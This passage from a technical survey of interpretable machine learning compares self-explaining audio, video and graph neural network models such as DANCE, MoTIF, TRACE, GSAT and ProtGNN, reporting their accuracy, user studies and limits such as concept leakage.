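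The gap generally widened with longer training clips. It also widened with more training data, especially on difficult recordings, perhaps because the network became better at using the neighbouring sounds. Leakage occurred even though PhiNet's prediction is a weighted average of phoneme scores, just as L2I's is a weighted sum of pattern activations.

### Prototypes and named voice qualities

APNet explains its classifications with prototypes, which are separate sounds that the recording resembles, whereas L2I's patterns pick out part of the recording itself. APNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a spectrogram and then rebuilds it, and compares recordings with prototypes in compressed form. Its similarity measure treats frequencies differently because the same shape at a higher frequency can be a different sound. Zinemanas and colleagues also used the prototypes to find and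 remove redundant parts of the model without losing accuracy, and they suggest that people could correct the model by editing the prototypes by hand.

*A Model You Can Hear* (Loiseau, Bouvier and colleagues, 2022) uses spectrograms as prototypes. The model learns plausible alterations for each prototype and selects the prototype that, once altered, best reproduces the recording. *AudioProtoPNet* (2024) applies prototypes to bird song, where several species may sing at once. It scores each species separately by the recording's similarity to that species' prototypes, so one recording can match several species.

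Most work on explaining audio models still highlights parts of the input, according to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026). Their own post-hoc method describes the hidden units of a trained music classifier with acoustic tags such as "soft" and "melodic". Several recent speech models instead base their predictions on named properties, as concept bottleneck models do for images.

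*A Concept-based approach to Voice Disorder Detection* (2025) trains the concept scores and the diagnosis jointly, on top of a pretrained speech network. It also tests a version in which each concept has an internal vector, the design that let information bypass the visible scores in the bird experiments. *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment* (2026) addresses depression and dysarthria, a disorder of speech control. It gives a simple classifier the mean and spread of each speaker's concept scores across all their clips. A simple classifier is less able to exploit hidden shortcuts in the scores, though it can't remove information that the scores already contain.

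The emotion recogniser in *From Speech to Editable Concepts* (2026) separates the two stages further. Existing tools extract the words, pitch, intensity, speech rate, and the speaker's age and gender, and a language model predicts the emotion from a text description of these properties. None of the tools were trained on emotion labels, so the emotion task could not reshape the concepts, as it can in joint training. A user can change one property, such as the pitch, and see whether the predicted emotion changes. However, a language model replaces the weighted sum in the final step, so the user can no longer read off how much each property contributed.

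## Video classifiers that explain with movements, objects and scenes

A speech model can base its explanation on pitch or speech rate because these properties have names, but most movements have no name. A single video frame can show a tennis racket or a court but not a stroke, and a written description of how the torso turns and the arm follows is hard to picture. The classifier may also have labelled the clip without using the stroke. If almost every tennis clip in the training data shows a court, the model can get the label right by recognising the court, and it may fail when somebody practises the same swing in a car park.

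A heat map over video frames can highlight a baseball player's upper body without showing whether the classifier used the twist of the torso, the jersey or both. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces DANCE, a concept bottleneck designed to separate such evidence into movement, object and scene concepts. Its explanations show movements as short sequences of body poses and describe objects and scenes in words.

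### Turning poses into concepts

DANCE makes its motion concepts from the training videos. A simple detector picks out key moments by comparing pixel values between frames, and DANCE cuts a short clip around each one. A pose estimator, a pretrained network that locates the body's joints, then records the position of every joint in every frame. DANCE discards sequences in which the estimator's confidence was low or a joint jumped implausibly far. Each remaining sequence is a list of joint coordinates, with no information about clothes, equipment or background.

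A clustering algorithm groups similar pose sequences from all the training videos, and each cluster becomes one motion concept. A video is labeled 1 for a concept if at least one of its clips fell into that cluster, and 0 otherwise. DANCE shows users each concept as the pose sequence closest to the middle of the cluster, so nobody has to describe the concept in words.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to list the object and scene concepts. For each action class, they asked it for the most important objects that commonly appear during the action and, separately, for the places where the action usually happens. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to the name of the class. A *vision-language model* then labels the videos. Such models learn from captioned pictures or videos to turn both images and text into lists of numbers called *embeddings*,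 so that a video and a fitting description have similar embeddings. The similarity between a video and the phrase "tennis court" becomes the video's label for that concept, without a person checking whether a court is visible.

The predictor starts from a backbone, a pretrained video network that summarises the whole video as one list of numbers and stays frozen throughout training. Lee and colleagues first train linear layers to predict the concept labels from the backbone's output. They then freeze these layers and train a final linear layer to predict the action from the concept scores alone, with a penalty that pushes many of the layer's weights to zero. To explain a prediction, DANCE ranks the concepts by FLINT's relevance score without the final division.

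The explanation objective never changes the backbone, and the action labels never change the concept scores, so this isn't joint training in FLINT's sense. The second restriction is probably an advantage, since joint training made the patch-based bird classifier's concept scores much less accurate.

DANCE separates movement from scene less than its three groups of concepts suggest. It uses the pose estimator only to produce training labels. When it classifies a new video, it computes the motion scores from the same whole-video summary as the scene scores. The architecture therefore allows the score for a swinging movement to rise because the video shows a tennis court.

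### Accuracy, user ratings and edits

The datasets are KTH (simple actions such as walking and boxing), Penn Action (mostly sports and exercise), HAA-100 (a reduced version of a collection of 500 short human actions) and UCF-101 (web videos in 101 classes). The comparison models in the last row describe movements in words, using phrases from GPT-4o or, on UCF-101, attributes written by experts. All the models use the same backbone.

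| Model | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone without concepts | 89.7% | 97.8% | 73.5% | 88.4% |
| DANCE | 91.1% | 98.1% | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Best concept model with movements in words | 89.9% | 97.7% | 66.5% | 86.8% |

Predicting through concepts lowered performance by 2.8 points on HAA-100 and 0.9 on UCF-101, but did not lower it on the two easier datasets. One comparison model used the same objects and scenes as DANCE and replaced only the poses with phrases. DANCE beat it on all four datasets, so poses seem to carry information about movement that the phrases leave out.

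Lee and colleagues also showed people a video with two explanations and asked which better helped them understand why the model had predicted the action. Participants chose DANCE's explanation more than 70% of the time against each of three alternatives: a heat-map method, a model with GPT-4o's phrases and a model with the expert attributes. In a second test, participants saw a concept next to six videos that activated it most strongly and rated how well it matched the movements. Pose concepts averaged 4.3 out of 5, the expert attributes 3.4 and GPT-4o's phrases 2.3.

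The second test supports using pose sequences as the unit of explanation, because people recognised the movements they represent. The first test is weaker evidence for more faithful explanations than Lee and colleagues claim. Participants could not know what the model had used, so they could judge only whether an explanation sounded reasonable.

Changing the model gives better evidence. DANCE misclassified a cricket shot as table tennis, mainly because of the scene concept "table tennis club". When Lee and colleagues switched that concept off, the motion concepts determined the prediction, and it became correct. They also reversed a video of a person bowing. DANCE then predicted a burpee, an exercise that ends with standing up, based on a motion concept for standing up. This shows that the model can respond to the direction of a movement, though it is a single example.

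A larger test used a version of UCF-101 with different backgrounds behind the people. DANCE misclassified many volleyball spikes. A suitable motion concept was active in these videos, but its weight for "volleyball spiking" was zero. Lee and colleagues set the weight to 1, which corrected 98 mistakes and caused one new one. With similar changes for golf and tennis swings, they report a rise in accuracy from 77.7% to 82.0% without retraining.

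Here the tennis-court problem became visible and was partly repaired. The motion score stayed active when the background changed, so in this class it wasn't just measuring the scene. The final layer had learned to classify without it, perhaps because the court or the net was enough in the original videos and the sparsity penalty removes weights that add little. The repair depended on a person who knew that the backgrounds had changed and which classes to fix.

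### Actions that poses can't describe

Pose concepts need a visible body, so they are no use for a close-up of hands tearing paper, a kitchen filmed from the cook's viewpoint, or water pouring from a jug. DANCE discards unreliable pose sequences, and its labelling rule treats a training video that loses all of them as containing none of the motion concepts. The model then learns to predict no movement from a video in which the body was only hidden.

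The coordinates are also two-dimensional, so the same throw filmed from the front and from the side produces different sequences, which may be assigned to different clusters and treated as different concepts. A pose also leaves out whatever the person is holding, so stirring soup and stirring paint look alike. DANCE uses its object concepts to make such distinctions. It separates "basketball shoot" from "volleyball set", which share several motion concepts, partly by subtle differences in movement and partly by the object concept "volleyball poles".

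DANCE also gives each concept a single score for the whole video. This score can show that a movement occurred, but not when or what came before it. It therefore can't capture the order of stages in an action, such as the wind-up, stride and release of a baseball pitch, or the many more stages of making breakfast.

### Following each concept through time

MoTIF, presented in *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), keeps timing information but not poses, and describes all its concepts in words. A vision-language model, Qwen 3 30B, receives a few training videos from each class together with the class label and lists the objects and actions in them. MoTIF then removes near-duplicates from the list.

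To classify a video, MoTIF divides it into windows of 8 to 32 frames, depending on the dataset. A frozen vision-language encoder measures the similarity between each window and each concept, producing a grid with one row per window and one column per concept. The grid is similar to the activations of L2I's sound patterns, except that every column has a name.

An ordinary transformer, the standard network for sequences, would now mix the columns. After mixing, the column labelled "bow" would also hold information about horses and running, and its name would no longer describe it. MoTIF instead gives each concept its own *attention*, a step that recomputes the value in one window as a weighted average over all windows. For one concept with activation xₜ in window t:

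weight of window u for window t ∝ exp(a·xₜ × b·xᵤ)

new value in window t = sum over u of (weight of u) × c·xᵤ

Here a, b and c are learned numbers specific to this concept. MoTIF also adds a code for each window's position to the activations, so that the order of the windows can matter.

Suppose a concept has activations 0, 2 and 1 in three windows, and a, b and c are all 1. Ignoring the position code, the products for the second window are 0, 4 and 2. The weights are about 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12, and the new value is 1.85, close to the old value of 2. For the first window all the products are 0, so the three weights are equal and the new value is 1. The concept was absent from the first window but is now moderately active there, because attention averaged in its activations from the other two.

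An explanation can therefore attribute a concept to a window even when that concept is visible only elsewhere in the video. Knab and colleagues give the example of a video of someone making a sandwich, where "bagel" is visible in a few windows but contributes throughout. They warn that a map of the attention weights shows which windows supplied context for a concept, and that the map alone shouldn't count as evidence for the prediction.

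After attention, MoTIF rescales each concept, makes its values positive and uses a linear layer to score every class in every window. It combines the windows with a soft maximum, so a few windows can determine the prediction. Training on the action labels adjusts the attention, the rescaling and the linear layer together. Unlike in DANCE, the classification objective can therefore alter a concept's values, though mostly by changing how that concept's own column of values develops over time.

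The columns are still slightly connected because the model normalises all concepts together at each moment. Knab and colleagues measured this connection by raising one concept slightly and recording how the others changed. On average, another concept changed by 0.14% as much as the raised one, compared with 6.82% in a variant designed to let concepts interact. Both figures are averages per concept, so small effects on many concepts could still add up.

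MoTIF explains its predictions in three ways. The global explanation ranks concepts by their contribution to the predicted class over the whole video, giving more weight to important windows. The local explanation ranks them for a single window. The temporal maps show the attention weights for one concept. In a film clip of a rider shooting a bow, the leading concepts were "bow", "mount" and "shoot". Setting "bow" to zero changed the prediction to "run". Removing the four windows in which the rider handles the bow changed it to "talk".

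Eight raters compared explanations that used only global concepts with ones that replaced half of them with local concepts. They preferred the mixed version in 55.6% of 72 ratings and the global version in 23.6%. Local concepts add little on UCF101, where a window's four leading concepts overlap with the whole video's by 92% on average. They add more on Breakfast, where people prepare one of ten dishes in several stages and the overlap is 67%.

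### What timing adds to accuracy

Knab and colleagues tested MoTIF on Breakfast, UCF101, HMDB51 (51 actions from films and web videos) and Something-Something V2 (SSv2). SSv2 has 174 classes, such as "putting something onto something", in which the object could be anything and the movement matters most.

| Model | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF101 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoTIF, largest video encoder | 87.5% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 40.4% |
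| Same encoder, windows averaged before classification | 75.8% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% |
| MoTIF, image encoder | 71.0% | 76.1% | 94.8% | 25.8% |
| VideoMAE V2 (no concepts) | – | 88.1% | 99.6% | 76.8% |

Keeping the windows separate helps most on Breakfast and hardly at all on UCF101. On SSv2, MoTIF reaches about half the accuracy of the best ordinary network. Fine-tuning a smaller video encoder on SSv2 raised MoTIF's result from 37.3% to 44.8%. In another experiment, letting the concepts mix freely in attention added up to 10.1 points, but the columns no longer matched their names. Named concepts seem insufficient for SSv2, since "tearing something into two pieces" and "tearing something just a little bit" involve the same objects and nearly the same action words. MoTIF confused these two classes in one published example.

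The image encoder in the third row uses only one randomly chosen frame from each window, so it scores an action concept such as "pouring" from a still picture. The published example explanations use this encoder, so they are less convincing as accounts of movement than the larger model's accuracy suggests.

Knab and colleagues also compare MoTIF with DANCE. With video encoders, MoTIF scored 97.0% to 98.0% on UCF-101 and 87.8% to 89.9% on HAA-100, while DANCE scored 87.5% and 70.7%. But DANCE's backbone reached only 88.4% and 73.5% without concepts, so much of the difference must come from the encoders. With a small image encoder, MoTIF scored one point higher than DANCE on UCF-101 and more than nine points lower on HAA-100. These results don't show whether words or poses are the better unit.

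To find out whether MoTIF uses the order of events, Knab and colleagues shuffled the windows at test time. They first built artificial sequences whose class depended only on order, such as rising or falling. MoTIF classified 87.0% of these correctly in the right order and 21.1% after shuffling, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Shuffling real videos lowered accuracy much less, by 0.7 to 2.1 points on Breakfast, at most 0.2 on UCF101 and about 3 on SSv2. MoTIF can therefore use order, but on these three datasets it mostly recognises what appears. The shuffling did not change the frames within each window, so the video encoder could still pick up brief movements.

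The predictions depend on a few concepts. Setting the most influential concept to zero changed about half the predictions on Breakfast. Removing the top four changed 97%, while removing four at random changed 9%. When the model was wrong but the correct class was among its top five, the researchers edited up to four concepts by hand throughout the video, which corrected 80% of the cases on Breakfast and 83% on HMDB51. These tests alter the scores inside the model, but they don't check whether the "bread" score falls when the bread is removed from the video. That kind of check exposed leakage in PhiNet's phonemes.

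### Whether detailed concepts help

A designer who uses words still has to decide how much each phrase should contain. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima, 2026) compares three levels of detail on the same videos. The videos come from YouCook2, which has cooking videos of about five minutes in 89 recipe types, and from the household part of ActivityNet, which has 44 classes. Both datasets include human-written descriptions.

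The most detailed set used the descriptions unchanged, such as "add some parmesan cheese and salt to pot". For the second set, a language model split each description into verb phrases, such as "add parmesan cheese to pot". The third and coarsest set contained separate objects ("parmesan cheese") and short actions ("add parmesan cheese"). After near-duplicates were removed, the three sets for YouCook2 had 8,376, 10,492 and 8,973 concepts.

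A frozen vision-language model scored six-second segments against every concept. For each segment, the system kept only the highest scores and set the rest to zero. A transformer then predicted the class from the sequence of scores. The table gives results with the top 20 scores and with all scores. For the coarse set, the system kept the top 20 objects and the top 20 actions.

| Concepts | YouCook2, top 20 | YouCook2, all | ActivityNet, top 20 | ActivityNet, all |
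|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions | 88.8% | 72.4% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Verb phrases | 89.3% | 75.3% | 93.0% | 89.7% |
| Objects and short actions | 89.5% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| No concepts (video features) | 90.7% | – | 94.3% | – |

The three sets perform about equally well, and each comes within two points of the model without concepts. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that coarse concepts are enough for such videos. They suspect that the encoder responds mainly to the central verb and object of a phrase, so the other words make little difference.

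The coarse set had the benefit of 40 scores per segment instead of 20, but this doesn't explain the result, because full descriptions with the top 40 reached 89.4% on YouCook2. A more serious reservation is that the coarse set still has almost 9,000 concepts, many as specific as "add vanilla". The experiment compares ways of phrasing a very large vocabulary, and doesn't test whether a list short enough for a person to read through would be enough.

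Yoshiyama and colleagues asked a language model for general cooking actions and ingredients, without showing it anything from the dataset, and obtained 1,895 concepts. Accuracy on YouCook2 fell only to 86.6%. Averaging the scores over time, which discards the order of the steps, gave 86.0% with the original coarse concept set. As with MoTIF, knowing which ingredients appear is enough to classify most videos correctly.

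Accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between these units, just as agreement was little help in choosing the size of L2I's dictionary. The sets may still differ a great deal for a reader. "Dissolve some miso and add it to the soup" is more informative than "miso", while a short action may be easier to check against a segment. Yoshiyama and colleagues leave user studies for future work.

The model's concepts are also harder to interpret than MoTIF's, because its first layer compresses the thousands of concept scores into 512 numbers, which attention then mixes. Each prediction is explained afterwards by setting one concept to zero throughout the video and measuring how much the correct class's probability drops. The largest drop from any single concept was about 0.007 for a video of miso soup and about 0.06 for one of spaghetti and meatballs. Yoshiyama and colleagues suggest that the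 evidence for miso soup is spread over several steps. Near-synonyms probably contribute too, since the two leading concepts for the soup both describe dissolving miso, and the model can still use one when the other is removed.

The method was more informative when the model misclassified a video of bulgogi as galbi, another Korean beef dish. The five most influential concepts described galbi and short ribs, and all counted against bulgogi.

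### Changing concepts in a forecast

Concepts that change over time could also help predict what happens next. *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a model that forecasts concept scores and uses them to predict the future activity. A user can change a current or forecast score and see how this affects later windows. In one coffee-making video, lowering the "coffee grinder" score to 0.1 changed the forecast two and three windows ahead from "add coffee" to no labelled activity.

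TRACE observes five windows of 32 frames and has a vocabulary of 128 concepts for each dataset. It converts the encoder's similarities to scores between 0 and 1, with a threshold and scale learned for each concept. Each update of a score combines its current value with weighted messages from other concepts in the same window, from the same concept in the previous window and from other concepts in the previous window. In log-odds form, the update is

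log-odds(new score) = log-odds(old score) + gate × (sum of messages)

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so if the gated messages add 1, the score rises to about 0.73. For each concept, TRACE keeps only the strongest incoming connections, at most 20 from other concepts in the same window and 20 from other concepts in the previous window. The predicted activity also sends messages to the concepts of later windows. To forecast, the model applies the update repeatedly. The same linear layer converts concept scores into activities for both observed and predicted windows.

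Everything except the frozen encoder trains together. The losses cover the current activity, the future activities, and the difference between the predicted concept scores and the scores the encoder later assigns to the real video.

Knab and colleagues tested TRACE's forecasts three windows ahead on Breakfast, MPII Cooking 2 and BARISTA, a collection of first-person videos that includes coffee making. TRACE was right in 42.9%, 38.7% and 67.4% of cases. A simpler version that copies the last observed concept scores reached 42.9%, 38.2% and 66.0%, so forecasting how the concepts change added at most 1.4 percentage points. When the activity had changed by the third window, TRACE was right in only 16% to 21% of cases, compared with 18% to 31% for an ordinary network using the same video features.

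Simply repeating the true current activity as the prediction would have been right in 75.0% of cases on Breakfast and 57.3% on MPII, well above TRACE's accuracy. This rule is given the current activity, whereas TRACE has to recognise it and does so correctly in about half the windows of these two datasets. TRACE's accuracy is low when the activity changes, which gives little support to Knab and colleagues' argument that it learns to predict such changes.

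TRACE is mainly meant for editing, and the editing results depend on what the editor knows. The table shows how many initially wrong forecasts became correct.

| Edits and the information behind them | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five concepts, from the observed video only | 2.7% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Five concepts, set to their true future scores | 20.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| True current activity | 3.3% | 35.3% | 23.3% |
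| True current activity and the next two | 8.0% | 63.3% | 46.0% |

Concept edits chosen with knowledge of the future corrected a fair share of TRACE's wrong forecasts and didn't spoil any correct ones. The same edits corrected only 2% to 7% of the mistakes in a densely connected model of equal size, so TRACE's sparse structure does make individual concepts more useful as controls. But edits based only on the observed video almost never helped. When Knab and colleagues let a vision-language model choose the edits without seeing the future, it corrected 10% to 13% of the wrong forecasts but lowered the average probability of the true activity.

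On Breakfast and MPII, the strongest control was the activity label. The researchers also tried to steer forecasts towards a chosen activity. A simple rule that edited only the model's estimate of the activity succeeded in 90.0% of cases on Breakfast and 85.3% on MPII. The same rule applied to concepts succeeded in 10.3% and 4.0%. A search that tried out each edit in the model reached 64.0% and 58.3% with concepts alone. The concepts can therefore steer the forecast, but people would have difficulty guessing from their names which ones to change.

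TRACE also draws its learned connections as arrows between concepts. The selected connections differed considerably between training runs, and reversing the five strongest changed the probability of the true activity by less than 0.1 percentage points. Knab and colleagues regard this small change as a sign of robustness and recommend the arrows for inspection rather than control. Even inspection calls for caution, because arrows that can be reversed with so little effect explain little about the prediction.

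### Whether the scores measure what their names say

Except for DANCE's poses, these systems define every concept by a vision-language model's similarity score. A window can be similar to "chopping board" because it contains one or because it shows a kitchen where one is likely. To check this directly in the TRACE experiments, Knab and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B, a vision-language model from a different family than the one that proposed the concepts, judge which concepts were present in frames from 300 windows. They then computed how often a concept's score is higher when the concept is present than when it is absent. Perfect separation would give 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

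For the observed windows, the results were 0.53 on BARISTA, 0.64 on Breakfast and 0.58 on MPII. The forecast scores match their names about as well as the observed scores do, as Knab and colleagues emphasise, but on BARISTA the observed scores barely match their names. The judge was a model and may have made many mistakes. One of the researchers labelled a subset of 240 examples by hand, and against these labels the forecast scores reached 0.74, with an uncertainty range of 0.64 to 0.84. This is more encouraging, though it rests on one person's judgement.

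Individual mistakes also support this. MoTIF classified a video of someone applying lipstick as "shaving beard" because the concept "barber chair" was active. According to Knab and colleagues, it was active because the person was sitting down, so the score had responded to something other than a barber chair. Zeroing the concept corrected the prediction, which shows how useful a readable bottleneck can be.

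A classifier can work well with such scores because each one is a fixed measurement of the video's embedding, and a few hundred or thousand of them preserve much of what the embedding contains, whatever the phrases mean. This would explain why the choice of vocabulary made so little difference. TRACE also stayed within 2.5 points of its original accuracy when Knab and colleagues replaced the separate lists with one generic list of 128 concepts for all three datasets. Running the same models with unrelated phrases, such as city names, would show how much of the accuracy depends on the concepts' meaning.

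Some concepts have the opposite problem and match the class too closely. For a film clip of a man eating an apple and throwing it away, MoTIF predicted "eat", and the concept that contributed most was also "eat". The explanation repeats the prediction, as FLINT's did when its attributes came from a layer too close to the output. DANCE and TRACE filter out phrases that resemble the class names, but such filters can't remove concepts like "volleyball poles", which aren't synonyms of a class but occur in hardly any other class.

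DANCE's motion concepts have a firmer basis than concepts labeled by similarity to a phrase, because their labels come from measured joint positions. The trained scores may not reproduce those labels well on new videos, however. To check, one could run the pose estimator on the test videos, with both original and replaced backgrounds, and compare the resulting pose clusters with the motion scores. If a score depended on the scene instead of the movement, it would stop matching the poses when the background was replaced.

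## Graph networks that select the edges they use

A *graph* consists of ready-made parts, unlike raw video, for which DANCE and MoTIF had to build concepts from poses and phrases. These parts are *nodes* and the *edges* that join pairs of them. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. Each node also has features, such as the atom's element. A typical task is to predict from the graph whether the molecule is mutagenic (able to cause genetic mutations).

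A *graph neural network*, or GNN, makes such predictions by *message passing*. It starts with a vector for each node that encodes the node's features. Each layer then updates every node's vector using those of its neighbours:

new vector of node v = update(old vector of v, sum of its neighbours' old vectors)

Here "update" is a small neural network. In a nitro group, for example, a nitrogen atom is bonded to two oxygens and to a carbon in the rest of the molecule. After one layer, the nitrogen's vector reflects all three neighbours. After two, the carbon's vector also reflects the oxygens, which it isn't bonded to. After the last layer, the network sums or averages all the node vectors and turns the result into class probabilities.

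Because of this mixing, one can't tell from the final vectors which bonds mattered. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, notes that explaining a GNN means identifying important nodes and edges as well as features. For a mutagenic molecule, the obvious candidate is a nitro group, which chemists associate with mutagenicity. Many self-explaining GNNs therefore explain their predictions with a *subgraph*, a selection of the graph's nodes and edges.

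### Choosing a subgraph before predicting

In the usual design, an *extractor* scores the edges and selects a subgraph, and a *classifier* predicts the label from that subgraph. The extractor is the interpreter and the classifier is the predictor, but unlike in FLINT, the interpreter comes first. Both parts are trained to predict the correct labels, and an extra term in the loss stops the extractor from selecting every edge.

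Post-hoc methods such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also select subgraphs, but they work on a GNN that has already been trained, searching for a subgraph that preserves its prediction. In *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, Miao, Liu and Li (2022) argue that a GNN trained on whole graphs may not make full use of the information in a fragment, which misleads the search. On Mutag, a set of molecules labelled by mutagenicity, PGExplainer and a similar method called GraphMask found good explanations in the first 5 to 10 passes through the data. With further training their loss kept falling but their explanations became much worse, so a user without known correct explanations to compare against wouldn't know when to stop.

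### GSAT: a keep-probability for every edge

Miao and colleagues' own system, Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), trains the extractor and classifier together. A GNN first computes a vector for every node in the full graph. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the edge's two nodes and outputs a *keep-probability* p between 0 and 1. At each training step, GSAT randomly keeps each edge with probability p and otherwise drops it. It uses a smooth approximation to these random draws so that training can adjust p. The same GNN then runs on the thinned graph, and a final layer predicts the label.

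The loss is

L = classification loss + β × (sum of the penalties for all edges)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For an edge with keep-probability p, the penalty is

p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The base rate r is a number that the designer chooses. The penalty measures how far the edge's random draw differs from one with probability r, in *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. For p = 0.9 and r = 0.5 it is

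0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

When p equals r, both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the penalty is 0. The table gives more values, including some for r = 0.7, GSAT's default.

| Keep-probability p | Penalty with r = 0.5 | Penalty with r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always dropped) | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 1 (always kept) | 0.69 | 0.36 |

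Suppose r is 0.5 and the correct prediction depends on the bond between a nitro group's nitrogen and one of its oxygens. At p = 0.5, the bond is missing from half the training draws, so the classifier makes more mistakes. Raising p to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.37β but makes these mistakes rarer. For a bond that doesn't help the prediction, raising p only adds to the penalty, so p stays near r. After training, the explanation consists of the edges with p close to 1.

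The penalty limits how much information about the original graph reaches the classifier, because its average is, apart from a constant, an upper bound on that information. GSAT thus applies the *information bottleneck* principle, which is to pass on only as much information about the input as is needed for an accurate prediction.

Earlier methods limited the size of the subgraph instead, or required it to be connected. Miao and colleagues object that the relevant part of a graph can have almost any size. The chemical groups that make a molecule less soluble in water range from a single chlorine atom to groups with ten carbons, and a molecule may have several in different places. A limit of five edges would cut off part of a large group and add irrelevant bonds to a small one. GSAT decides about each edge separately, so it can select one edge in one molecule and twelve scattered edges in another.

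With r = 0.7, the penalty for dropping an edge with certainty is more than three times the penalty for keeping it with certainty, so the penalty does not simply favour small subgraphs. Miao and colleagues found that values of r between 0.5 and 0.9 often gave the best explanations, and that values near 0, which push GSAT towards sparse subgraphs, often made explanations worse or less consistent.

### Scores on planted motifs

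Miao and colleagues scored the explanations on datasets in which the relevant edges are known. BA-2Motifs contains random graphs with one of two small patterns, or *motifs*, attached. The motif, a "house" or a ring of five nodes, determines the label. In Mutag, nitro and amino groups count as the correct explanation. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of small image patches, and the correct explanation is the patches that contain part of the digit.

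Each graph in the Spurious-Motif dataset combines a motif, which determines one of three labels, with a base such as a tree or a ladder. In the training data, each motif appears by design on one particular base with probability b, so a network can often guess the label from the base. In the test data, motifs and bases are paired at random, so the base no longer predicts the label.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the probability that a randomly chosen relevant edge ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Random ranking gives 50%. DIR is another self-explaining GNN. In the last row, GSAT starts from a trained GNN and continues training it.

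| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4% | 62.0% | 59.0% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 58.9% |
| PGExplainer | 84.6% | 60.9% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| GraphMask | 92.5% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| DIR | 82.8% | 64.4% | 32.4% | 78.2% | 77.7% | 49.1% |
| GSAT, from scratch | 98.7% | 99.6% | 83.4% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 72.0% |
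| GSAT, from a trained GNN | 97.4% | 97.8% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 83.6% |

In 2022 these were strong results, especially on Mutag. Miao and colleagues reported lower post-hoc scores there than the PGExplainer paper had, because they did not pick a favourable GNN to explain, but GSAT also beat those earlier scores (87.3% for PGExplainer on Mutag). Its advantage is less clear on Spurious-Motif, where GSAT trained from scratch scored below DIR at b = 0.7 and about the same as PGExplainer at b = 0.9.

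GSAT usually reduced accuracy little or not at all. Added to GIN, a standard GNN, it raised accuracy from 95.7% to 96.2% on MNIST-75sp and from 39.9% to 52.7% on Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5. With PNA, a stronger GNN, however, training GSAT from scratch lowered accuracy on Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9 from 61.4% to 57.0%.

GSAT's explanations were much worse without the random draws. On Spurious-Motif with b = 0.7, its explanation score fell from 74.1% to 65.9% without the penalty, and to 55.8% when the network multiplied each message by p instead of randomly keeping or dropping the edge. One likely reason is that a message multiplied by 0.3 still gets through, and later layers can amplify it. The result suggests caution in using a GNN's ordinary attention weights as explanations.

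A high motif score shows that the extractor found the edges the dataset's designers intended it to find, but not that the classifier used them. At b = 0.9, GSAT with GIN scored 72.0% for its explanations but classified only 44.2% of the graphs correctly, where guessing would give 33%. Its extractor usually ranked the motif above the base, but the classifier got most labels wrong even though the motif determines the label.

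GSAT can have such a gap because it drops edges but keeps all the nodes, so an atom's features still contribute to the final sum even if every bond around it has been dropped. It also computes the keep-probabilities from node vectors that already include information from their surroundings, so leakage is possible here too. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that self-explaining GNNs often select different edges when they are run again on their own explanation, although the differences are mainly among unimportant edges.

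### Comparing a graph with prototypes

Chemists often judge a new molecule by its resemblance to known ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, apply this idea to GNNs. ProtGNN learns a fixed number of prototypes for each class and classifies a graph by its similarity to them. An ordinary GNN turns the input graph into a vector h, and each prototype is a vector p of the same length. With d as the distance between them, the similarity is

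ln((d² + 1)/(d² + 0.0001))

The similarity is about 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 when d² is 0.1 and 0.7 when d² is 1. A final layer converts the similarities to class probabilities.

ProtGNN adds three terms to the classification loss to shape its prototypes. The first pulls each training graph towards at least one prototype of its own class, the second pushes it away from prototypes of other classes, and the third keeps prototypes of the same class from becoming nearly identical.

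A chemist can't interpret a prototype that is only a vector, so every few passes through the data ProtGNN replaces each prototype with the vector of a real subgraph from a training graph of the same class. Checking every possible subgraph would take too long, so ProtGNN uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search starts from a whole graph, repeatedly removes outer nodes, and mostly explores the removals that have so far led to the subgraphs most similar to the prototype. *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2022) instead trains a generator that produces the prototype graphs from their vectors.

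ProtGNN can show that a molecule resembles a prototype, but not which part of it does. ProtGNN+ adds an extractor that selects the part of the input most similar to each prototype. The extractor scores edges much as GSAT does, but also takes the prototype as input. The penalty applies only when the scores add up to more than a fixed budget B, so the designer again has to decide in advance how large the relevant part may be.

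### Subgraphs that explain a whole class

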